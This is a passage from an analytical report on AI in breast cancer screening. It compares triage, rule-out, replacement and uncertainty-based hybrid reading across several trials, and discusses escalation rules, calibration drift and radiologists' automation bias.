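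Results also depend on the software. In data from one American medical centre, using a different system to rule out half of the mammograms reduced sensitivity from 90.6% to 82.7%. That is a much larger loss than Bergan and colleagues found when they ruled out slightly more than half.

These simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did before. In AITIC they read differently, because they had AI support and cancer was much more common among the mammograms they read. Applying the European score to AITIC gives about 68 for the AI strategy and 59 for double reading. The increase in recalls failed the non-inferiority test, but by this measure it is a minor drawback, at six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer detected.

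The weak point is the figure of 111. Fan and colleagues derived it from European data on how detection rises with recalls, assuming that radiologists already recall the right number of women. It therefore reflects programmes' current practice rather than women's preferences, although women who preferred more recalls to more missed cancers would probably agree with its direction. It also gives no value to having a person make the decision.

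### Replacing one reader

When AI replaces one of the two readers, one radiologist reads every mammogram at first, whatever score the AI gives it. The best-known early trial of this approach is ScreenTrustCAD, which ran at the Capio S:t Göran hospital in Stockholm and published its results in 2023. The same research group had earlier simulated leaving some mammograms unread by any radiologist, and the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes the results as promising. The trial was more cautious and had radiologists read every mammogram.

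AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a paired non-inferiority study of software called Insight. Two radiologists read the mammograms of all 55,581 women without seeing the AI result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a case went to a consensus meeting if the software's score exceeded a set level, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI. Because two radiologists read every case, as in AITIC, the trial did not show how a radiologist behaves when no colleague reads the same mammograms.

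Hernström and colleagues report that one reader with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers without it in ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study of 15,953 women, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that the software may explain the difference, or that MASAI's radiologists benefited from seeing the AI's findings while they read. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists in Stockholm saw the AI's findings only at the consensus meeting.

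Britain's EDITH trial will compare replacement and triage directly. Its ISRCTN registry entry lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, which University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer* rounds up to nearly 700,000. The trial randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their mammograms read the same way. Each centre will use both methods as well as ordinary double reading, so differences between centres won't distort the comparison. Each centre gets one AI product, chosen at random. Women take part unless they opt out.

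EDITH should give more precise results than MASAI because it is larger. If its three arms are equal, each would have 220,000 women, about four times as many as each arm of MASAI. If interval cancers were as common as in Sweden and the ratio were again 0.88, the confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.02 instead of 0.65 to 1.18. Randomising by day might widen the interval slightly, but British women wait three years between screens, so more interval cancers can appear, which should narrow it. EDITH therefore has a reasonable chance of showing whether AI reduces interval cancers, which MASAI could not.

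The objectives on ISRCTN describe the triage arm only as "using AI for triage", which could mean routing or rule-out. Anyone citing EDITH as evidence of what the public accepts will need to check which it was. Norway and Australia also have randomised trials under way, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

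### Sorting or support?

In MASAI, most mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two, and radiologists could see each mammogram's AI score and marks on the suspicious ones. Lång and colleagues combined these changes deliberately, expecting that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms and a high score would make them look harder. Because the changes were tested together, the trial alone can't show how much each contributed to the result.

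To separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks, a trial would need four groups: ordinary double reading, double reading with the scores and marks visible, routing with them hidden, and routing with them visible. MASAI included only ordinary double reading and routing with the scores and marks visible.

Other evidence suggests that the AI's decision support increases cancer detection, while its triage reduces radiologists' workload. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Using only one reader for most women should therefore have lowered detection slightly, but in MASAI it rose by 1.4 per 1,000.

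Before AITIC, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues studied AI support in Córdoba with two radiologists still reading every examination (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, 2023). According to Hernström and colleagues, detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared these women with women screened earlier, not with a randomised group, so it may exaggerate the effect. But detection rose by more than it did in either trial, even though the study didn't sort mammograms.

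A programme that used the software only to sort mammograms, and hid its scores and marks from radiologists, should therefore not expect to detect 29% more cancers. Hiding them might still be sensible if it protected radiologists' independent judgement, but it would probably reduce the benefit.

The way radiologists used the AI may also have changed during MASAI. Routing found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% more among all of them. Subtracting the earlier counts gives roughly 94 cancers with routing and 59 with double reading among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suspect that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more, though chance could account for some of the increase. If they are right, a service introducing AI might not see the full benefit in its first year, and greater trust could eventually make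 radiologists less careful.

### Who gets two readers, one or none

The workflows meet the two meanings of human control that divided the Australian women to different degrees.

| Workflow | A person decides every normal result | People control the system |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, as in MASAI | Yes, usually one radiologist who knows the score | Yes, if they monitor the score that triggers a second reading |
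| Rule-out, as in AITIC's AI strategy | No, software decides for 64% of women | Yes, if they set the threshold and look for cleared cancers |
| Replacement, as tested in ScreenTrustCAD | Yes, one radiologist, or a consensus meeting after a flag | Yes, if they monitor which cases the software flags |

Radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39% of the 655 women with the very highest scores, even though recall was the default for that group. In a Lancet news release that AJMC quotes, Gommers said the trial does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. That fairly describes what the trial tested, but it does not mean a radiologist is equally useful at every score.

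The evidence for two readers is strongest at a score of 10, where one mammogram in 14 showed a cancer. Mammograms scoring 8 or 9 need at least one reader, since radiologists would find about one cancer for every four hours spent reading them. For scores of 1 to 7, the choice between one reader and none depends much more on values. A programme could combine the approaches by assigning two readers to mammograms scoring 10, one to those scoring 8 or 9, and none to the rest. In the first 39,996 women of MASAI's routing group, this would have required 84% fewer initial readings than double reading. None of these trials tested that combination.

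It would also have missed six cancers and spared 253 women a needless recall. At Fan and colleagues' European exchange rate, 253 false alarms are about as bad as two missed cancers, so the women would have been slightly worse off overall, by the equivalent of about four missed cancers. Radiologists would have saved about 600 hours, but that is hard to justify in a programme with enough staff. Where a shortage delays the assessment of women who already have a suspicious mammogram, spending those hours on assessments might do more good.

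## How are uncertain or disputed cases passed to radiologists?

A programme that gives most mammograms one human reader or none needs a rule for when to add more. Women and clinicians want doubtful cases to reach a radiologist, so the rule has to define which cases count as doubtful. Studies have used four triggers for escalation.

| Trigger | What happens next | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot process the images | The mammogram gets ordinary reading | Any error on images the software can process |
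| The risk score falls between two thresholds | Radiologists decide | Cancers with very low scores |
| A measure of the software's uncertainty is high | Radiologists decide | Cancers the software confidently rates as normal |
| Software and reader disagree | The reader looks again, or colleagues review the case | Cancers that both overlook |

Disagreement can arise only after a person has read the mammogram, so it can't help a woman whose images nobody reads. The other three triggers work before anyone reads the mammogram.

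### Images the software cannot read

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, the software did not analyze 1,260 examinations, or 10.4% of those sent to it, because they fell outside its intended use. De Vries and colleagues report that another 4,992 never reached the software because an old coding error timed out radiographers' sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two people read every mammogram anyway, so no woman missed a reading.

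A rule-out programme would have to find those readers at short notice. If the software can't process 10.4% of mammograms and clears half of the rest, the programme in the earlier example needs about 11,040 readings instead of 10,000. A fault like Aberdeen's would raise that to about 13,650. The programme also has to make sure that mammograms without a score go to readers. If its computers treated a missing score as a low one, women would receive normal results after a technical fault even though neither a person nor the software had examined their images.

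### Putting a number on doubt

Germany's PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, used a version of decision referral, the two-threshold design described earlier, in live screening from July 2021 to February 2023. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tagged mammograms as normal, and another, tuned to raise few false alarms, triggered a warning for the most suspicious ones. The thresholds were meant to give about 60% of mammograms a normal tag and 1.5% a warning. For the rest, the software displayed neither, and radiologists read the images as they would have without it.

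*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024) simulated the use of AI as a "high confidence filter" and as a second reader on past mammograms from Victoria, Australia. These uses improved sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5% over current practice.

Researchers can also calculate uncertainty as a quantity of its own, often as entropy. If p is the probability that a suspicious region is cancer, its entropy is

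H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.02, the entropy is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14. It rises to 0.88 at p = 0.30 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.50. Above 0.50 it falls again, so a region that is 98% likely to be cancer also has an entropy of about 0.14. Low entropy means only that the software gives a firm answer, which could be either cancer or no cancer.

A programme can use entropy for escalation by setting a limit and sending every case above it to a radiologist. *TAM-Chain* (2026), a study of thyroid cell samples, describes referring doubtful samples to pathologists in the same way.

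### The Dutch hybrid strategy

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this kind of escalation on 41,469 past screening examinations from Utrecht. They came from 15,522 women and included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the radiology society that published the study. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* explains the procedure:

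1. The software finds suspicious regions and estimates how likely each is to be malignant.
2. It combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination, and separately calculates an uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its score.
4. Otherwise the software decides alone. It recalls the woman if the score is above a second threshold and gives her a normal result if it is below.

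The researchers chose the two thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half. They wanted to send radiologists as few examinations as possible without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. The best of the eight measures of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.

The table converts the results to 10,000 examinations and adds two alternatives that the researchers tested.

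| Strategy | Examinations radiologists read | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 10,000 | 239 | 67 |
| Hybrid | 6,190 | 236 | 66 |
| Double reading of high scores only | 9,110 | Similar | Similar |
| AI alone | 0 | 528 | Similar |

The hybrid's confidence intervals are 216 to 255 recalls and 55 to 77 cancers, after correcting the units in The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. AI alone did much worse, catching only about 62% of cancers when the researchers made it as specific as two radiologists, according to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025).

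Radiologists would read 38% fewer examinations, but they would probably save less than 38% of their time. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If the examinations removed in Utrecht were as quick to read as PRAIM's normal ones, radiologists would save about 26% of their time.

The entropy limit sends radiologists the examinations that the software classifies with high uncertainty, which more often involved younger women and dense breasts. Cancer was about as common among these examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). Routing by score, as in MASAI, instead concentrates cancers among the mammograms that two people read.

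The software's AUC, the chance that it scores a random examination with cancer higher than a random one without, was 0.96 for certain examinations and 0.87 for uncertain ones. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. The cases passed to radiologists are therefore ones that they find difficult too, although they still caught more of the cancers in this group than the software did.

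### Clearing and recalling without a radiologist

The hybrid strategy lets software make the final decision both to recall some women and to give others a normal result. The software would decide 19% of recalls, or about 45 of the 236 in the table. It would also give normal results to nearly 3,800 of the 10,000 women without a radiologist looking at their images.

Verboom suggests that women might find the strategy more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed the software's recalls. Two readings for each of those 45 women would add 90 to the 12,380 initial readings that the hybrid already requires, an increase of less than 1%. This review would also meet the wish of the Dallas patients who wanted a radiologist to check an abnormal AI result before they had more tests. However, radiologists might cancel some correct recalls.

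Reviewing the recalls would not help the women whose mammograms the software clears. Anyone who wants a person to judge every mammogram would still see this version as rule-out triage, with a different way of choosing which mammograms to clear.

### Two cut-offs under another name

Verboom argues that software should report its certainty as well as a probability, because neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions. But entropy, the measure that worked best in Utrecht, is calculated from a probability. It rises until the probability reaches 50% and then falls, so any limit on entropy is equivalent to two cut-offs on the probability. A limit of 0.72, for instance, lets the software decide when the probability is below 20% or above 80%.

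The probability is for the most suspicious region, not the examination score divided by 100, as RSNA's captions for three sample examinations show. The table uses the formula above to work back from each examination's uncertainty to the probability that would produce it.

| Examination score | Uncertainty | Implied probability for the region | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.57 | About 13% | Certain |
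| 40 | 0.86 | About 28% | Uncertain |
| 44 | 0.98 | About 42% | Uncertain |

If the researchers used this formula, their lower cut-off was between 13% and 28%, and their upper one between 72% and 87%. The strategy would then be close to decision referral, except that its thresholds apply to one region and are equally far from 50%.

This complicates the comparison with double reading of high scores only, in which radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations, compared with 61.9% under the hybrid. In that alternative, the software cleared women who scored below a single cut-off and never recalled anyone, so it couldn't make up for a cleared cancer by recalling a woman whose cancer the radiologists had missed. Some of the hybrid's advantage may come from letting software recall women, which doesn't require a measure of uncertainty. Testing two cut-offs on the examination score, one for clearing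 women and one for recalling them, would show how much.

Some measures contain information that a single probability lacks. In Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods the Dutch team tried, the software assesses the same region many times with random parts of its network switched off. Another approach compares several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. If every network in an ensemble gives a region a 50% chance of being cancer, the images may be ambiguous. If half the networks give 2% and half give 98%, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still 1, but the networks' estimates differ widely.

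*Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) tries to use this difference. Another network receives each ensemble member's probability and two kinds of entropy, one calculated across the ensemble's answers and one from their average. It learns to either diagnose or defer, and a weight set during training controls how readily it defers. In the Utrecht data, however, simple measures worked at least as well as those that needed more computation.

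### Confident errors

*TAM-Chain* distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise in the data, such as a blurred image, from uncertainty caused by cases unlike those in the model's training data. The second kind is more dangerous for screening because it doesn't always produce an uncertain score. Five networks trained on similar mammograms might all assign a 2% probability of cancer to a mammogram showing an unusual tumor. The entropy would be only 0.14, the networks' scores would match, and the woman would get a normal result.

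The hybrid strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found in Utrecht. The woman was 52, and her mammogram showed calcifications that turned out to be an in situ cancer. The software gave the examination a score of 30 and classified its prediction as certain. The first human reader saw nothing suspicious, the second did, and arbitration led to a recall.

One missed cancer among roughly 20,700 test examinations is reassuring, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the miss rate. A programme that missed an average of five cancers per 20,700 examinations would sometimes miss only one by chance.

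Lowering the entropy limit would catch some errors of this kind, but radiologists would have more mammograms to read. It can't catch a cancer when the software puts the probability of cancer near zero. To find those cancers, a programme needs information from outside the software, such as interval cancers, checks on a sample of cleared mammograms, or a human reading.

### When the software flags what readers cleared

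Software can also serve as a safety net by prompting radiologists to reconsider mammograms they have already called normal. In PRAIM, the radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist called it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the region. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 came back for tests, and 204 of those (38%) had cancer, compared with 15% of recalled women in the whole study.

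Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the safety net. This may be a slight overstatement, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of the same women. Still, the figure is consistent with the overall comparison. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the safety net accounts for at most 0.8 per 1,000 of that difference. Recall rates were similar (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without). Thirty per cent of the safety-net cancers were in situ, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study, so some of the extra detection may be overdiagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

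Radiologists could also miss alerts unintentionally by reading mammograms outside the AI viewer. They chose which viewer to use for each mammogram, and some read the normal-tagged ones in the AI viewer before switching to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and its annotations did not display properly for colleagues using other software at consensus conferences. In the group read without AI, 3,140 mammograms scored high enough for an alert, but no radiologist could see it. A service that wants a safety net therefore needs one viewer that radiologists are willing to use for difficult cases.

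In PRAIM, radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms tagged as normal to a consensus conference because they suspected cancer. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or 94 false alarms for each cancer, compared with fewer than two for the safety net. Using Fan and colleagues' European figure, which treats 111 false alarms as equivalent to one detected cancer, overruling the normal tags was only just worthwhile. If the mammograms tagged as normal had gone unread, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower, assuming radiologists would have read everything else in the same way.

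### A panel in Aberdeen

In GEMINI, two or three senior readers, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed every mammogram that the software had flagged for recall but routine reading had not. They saw the software's recommendation and up to three outlined regions. When they recalled a woman, a clinician told her that AI had found an area needing further tests.

The panel reviewed 1,345 of 10,889 mammograms and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive. The panel spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of its reviews and found three of the cancers in those. In more than half of the cases it dismissed, the panel had checked the woman's earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. The software did not use earlier images, so a version that could compare them might have avoided many of its flags.

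If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the reviews would total about 12 hours, or roughly one hour of the panel's time per cancer. With two or three panel members, that is roughly two or three hours of staff time per cancer, compared with 100 hours of reading per cancer among MASAI's low-scoring mammograms. But AI saves less work overall when the panel is larger. Combining the reviews with GEMINI's cautious rule for replacing the second reader would cut human readings by 31% with one reviewer, 25% with two and 19% with three.

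Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, where a person had decided against recall. The software's marks may have changed the result, but so may the panel's seniority and its instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. A study could separate these effects by giving the same panel some mammograms that the software had not flagged.

### The French second reading

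In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. Tourasse and colleagues (2026), whose study Yao and Chae discuss, tested whether software could choose which of these need the second reading. The study's register entry on MedPath describes 55,589 mammograms taken at six centres between 2015 and 2019.

Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the software rated 76.6% of mammograms as low risk. An additional 183 recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. These recalls more plausibly came from the human second readers than from the software, to which Murphy attributes them, because software would not normally recall a woman it had rated as low risk.

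If so, second readers found about one cancer per 4,600 mammograms. Had they read only the 23.3% that the software did not rate as low risk, they would have found 11 of the 12 cancers, or one per 1,200 mammograms. They found only one cancer in the other 42,600. A programme could drop those second readings and still have a radiologist read every woman's mammogram once.

The three studies measured different things, so the table is more useful for comparing their designs than for ranking them. Its rates are per 10,000 mammograms. The French column shows what second readers found without software.

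| | PRAIM | GEMINI | French study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks again | The same radiologist, then a consensus conference | Two or three senior readers | A second radiologist |
| What they see | An alert and a marked region | A recommendation and up to three marked regions | The images, without AI |
| Mammograms reviewed | 86 | 1,235 | 10,000, or 2,330 if software chose them |
| Extra recalls | 21 | 51 | 33 |
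| Cancers added | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Reading time | Median of 99 seconds for the whole examination | Usually up to 30 seconds for the review | Not measured with AI |

PRAIM's software raised few alerts, and readers accepted nearly half of them. GEMINI's software raised many more, but the panel recalled only 4% of the women it flagged. With a higher threshold, GEMINI's software would have flagged 896 mammograms instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. A service short of senior readers would probably prefer that setting.

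### How readers judge cancers that only software flags

A flag helps a woman only if the radiologist reviewing it believes there is something to investigate. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) selected from 1,829 past examinations 11 cancers that the AI software had flagged and at least one radiologist had missed, and 15 for which the opposite was true. Fourteen other radiologists then assessed all 26 without knowing which group each belonged to.

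| | Missed by a radiologist, flagged by AI | Missed by AI, flagged by a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 21 mm | 9 mm |
| Rated very likely malignant | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| Rated uncertain | 40.3% | 41.4% |
| Rated unlikely to be malignant | 18.8% | 29.0% |
| No visible lesion | 15.6% | 29.0% |

The cancers that radiologists had missed were larger and, on average, looked more suspicious. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists often overlooked these cancers or mistook their calcifications for benign ones, whereas the software tended to find the smaller cancers but score them too low. This supports showing radiologists where to look, but also keeping a human reading, since radiologists had noticed small cancers that the software passed over.

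The radiologists barely agreed on which of the cancers flagged by AI looked malignant. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The outcome of a review may therefore depend heavily on who does it. If each reviewer independently had a 32.5% chance of rating such a cancer as very likely malignant, at least one of two would do so 54% of the time, and at least one of three 69% of the time. A panel gains from this only if one member's vote is enough for a recall, and that rule would also recall more healthy women. If a recall needs a majority, adding members may not help.

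The study probably somewhat overstates how readily readers suspect cancer, since every case contained cancer and the readers knew the cases were likely to be difficult. They also used ordinary computer monitors and had no further information about the patients. In GEMINI, only one flag in 122 led to a cancer diagnosis, so reviewers had good reason to doubt each flag.

### When the same score stops meaning the same thing

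Thresholds work only while scores stay well calibrated. This means that, of the cases given a 2% probability of cancer, about 2% have it. Software can rank mammograms well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every case half the probability it should.

Suppose a service sends examinations to radiologists when the entropy is above 0.6. A region with a 20% probability of cancer has an entropy of 0.72, so radiologists read the examination. If a new scanner makes the software give the same tissue a probability of 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 and the woman gets a normal result without a radiologist reading her examination. The service would have fewer uncertain cases, and staff could easily mistake the lighter workload for an improvement. They would notice an upward shift in low scores much sooner, because it would give them more to read.

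The software's vendor recommended recalibrating it before the GEMINI study, but the researchers lacked the time and could not meet the governance requirements, so they used thresholds from older local data. The software then flagged 14.6% of mammograms, up from 13.0% in the earlier study, possibly because of an update to the X-ray machines' software. The researchers paused further changes to the machines during the study, but a routine service can't put off updates indefinitely. De Vries and colleagues suggest continued monitoring, perhaps with artificial breasts imaged before and after each change.

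PRAIM covered 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. Its thresholds came from separate German data, and the share of mammograms tagged as normal was close to the planned 60%. The vendor monitored the software's predictions during the study. Tracking this share helps spot faults, but a stable share doesn't prove that the software still clears the right women. Van Winkel and colleagues found that one product's AUC varied from 0.85 to 0.95 across six European datasets, although the datasets differed in patients as well as scanners. Ten of the 11 cancers that radiologists had missed came from the Padua dataset, and the researchers could not explain why.

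The Dutch hybrid has been tested more narrowly, using examinations from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, without tomosynthesis. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study. A French trial already listed by Syfrah tests a simpler rule. If the first reader sees nothing suspicious, a radiologist gives a second reading only when the software's score is high enough. What's Up Doc's *Dépistage du cancer du sein* (2026) reported the launch of Britain's EDITH trial in November. One arm of that trial pairs a radiologist with AI, which should produce many disagreements to study.

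Verboom told AJMC (2025) that she does not expect the Dutch figures to carry over directly to single reading in the United States. An uncertain case there would go to the one usual reader, and a dispute with the software would require a second reader. One American workflow with a "Safeguard Review" brought generalist radiologists up to the level of specialists. But according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Schiaffino and Cozzi questioned in an editorial whether that review used readers' time efficiently.

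## Does a radiologist who sees the AI result still give an independent judgement?

Routing and escalation both rely on a radiologist to notice when the software is wrong. But radiologists who have seen the software's result judge the images differently from those who have not. They sometimes follow a wrong result, a tendency known as automation bias, or dismiss a correct one.

### Second readers in a French experiment

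In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared how radiologists treat a first opinion from AI with how they treat one from a colleague. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with the boxes visible. The study randomised whether the boxes came from the software or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add boxes, and made the final decision.

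| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity after second reader | Specificity alone | Specificity after second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

A second radiologist raised sensitivity by about six percentage points when the first reading was a colleague's, but by less than two when it was the software's. Automation bias does not seem to be the main reason for the smaller gain, because second readers dismissed 13 correct marks, all of them made by the software. If half of the 368 readings of breasts with cancer began with AI, as planned in the randomisation, those dismissals lowered sensitivity in that half by about seven points. If the radiologists had accepted the marks, one reader with the software would have found at least as many cancers as two readers.

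Readers had reason to be wary of the software, since 304 of the 420 areas it marked were harmless. After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI, mainly because readers dismissed its false alarms. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%).

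Second readers were much less helpful when the first reader, human or software, had missed a cancer. This happened in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed the cancer in 32 of them.

The study is better evidence of how second readers behave than of how a screening programme would perform. At the usual rate of cancer in screening, the AI-first arrangement would recall 20.8% of women and the human-first one 16.8%, both far more than any programme described so far. Readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and one of the researchers works for the software's maker.

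### Following a wrong result

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of automation bias in this field. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, while showing them a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

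The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience only partly protected them against wrong suggestions. A wrong category does not always mean a wrong decision, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same result for the woman.

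*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a later British experiment that used real software and its real mistakes. Ten National Health Service readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without AI (about ten) and 39% with it (five or six).

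The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. With AI, readers fixated on points in these images 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% is too small to explain so many extra misses by itself. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and discounted them because the software had marked nothing there.

False prompts seemed to do less harm. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false prompts, but a low score beside a mark may also reassure them. The software displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with marks scoring 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. If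 the low scores reassured readers, the better specificity was partly due to deference to the AI as well.

### What a reader expects to find

Readers also respond to how common cancer is among the mammograms they are given. An earlier Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), used 758 mammograms from routine screening between 2010 and 2013, half of them from women who had cancer at the time or within two years. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms with consensus discussions, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The researchers did not tell the radiologists how common cancer was.

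| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone, before any consensus | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the radiologists became readier to flag a mammogram as they gradually realised that many of the women had cancer, and that using the software, whose threshold matched ordinary screening, then partly reversed this change. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it.

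Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this pull towards the software's threshold from a second kind of automation bias, in which readers make more mistakes because they trust wrong results. The pull isn't necessarily harmful. Among the 10,000 women in the earlier example, the difference between the second and third rows is four more missed cancers and nearly 1,900 fewer women with a false alarm. No programme will face that exact choice, since none recalls a third of its healthy women, but a programme could use the same effect to make its readers more consistent.

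The radiologists changed their minds mainly about doubtful cases. One of them withdrew 102 of 251 suspicions after seeing the AI result, and 32 of those 102 women had cancer. All but five of the withdrawals were for mammograms in the middle category of the five-point scale. Women and clinicians want a person to decide doubtful cases, but these are also the cases where the AI result most easily changes that person's judgement.

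If a list with many cancers makes radiologists more suspicious, a low-risk list should make them less suspicious. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to routine work. Six radiologists who later read the same 100 in one session missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed during routine work.

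Radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 mammograms on MASAI's low-risk list, a rate about fifty times lower than that of targets in the hardest laboratory condition. A British reader who did the required minimum of 5,000 a year entirely from such a list would find about one cancer a year. The reader would also know, from the score or from the list itself, that the software had rated the mammograms low-risk. These experiments don't show how much further sensitivity would fall, and a direct test would have to be enormous, since 50,000 such mammograms would yield only about ten cancers.

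### Why laboratory results may mislead

These experiments include a high proportion of cancers because they would otherwise need tens of thousands of mammograms. Readers therefore expect cancer, and a recall has no consequences for anyone. The software is also wrong far more often than in practice. Its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the 2023 experiment and in 28 of 60 in the British one.

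This distortion can make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. The software is seldom wrong in daily work, so readers have far fewer chances to follow it into a mistake, and nobody should expect sensitivity across a whole programme to drop from 71% to 39%. But readers who rarely catch the software in an error have little reason to stay suspicious, so they may be more likely to miss each error that does occur. Most of the British readers' long experience was with mammograms rather than AI. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a decline in its performance after an update.

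### Fatigue and loss of skill

Low-risk lists are also monotonous. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites vigilance research that predicts people will miss targets more often when targets are rare, but those experiments used brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. AI might reduce fatigue by cutting the number of readings, or increase it by filling a session with images that almost never show cancer. A programme could use some of the time it saves to shorten sessions.

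Faster reading may be a sign that radiologists are deferring to the AI. In the Swedish study, the average reading took 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it, and radiologists in PRAIM also spent less time on mammograms tagged as normal. But some of the time saved is legitimate, because an easy image needs less study. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that readers learn to notice when they speed up, since they can't feel automation bias the way they feel tiredness (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*).

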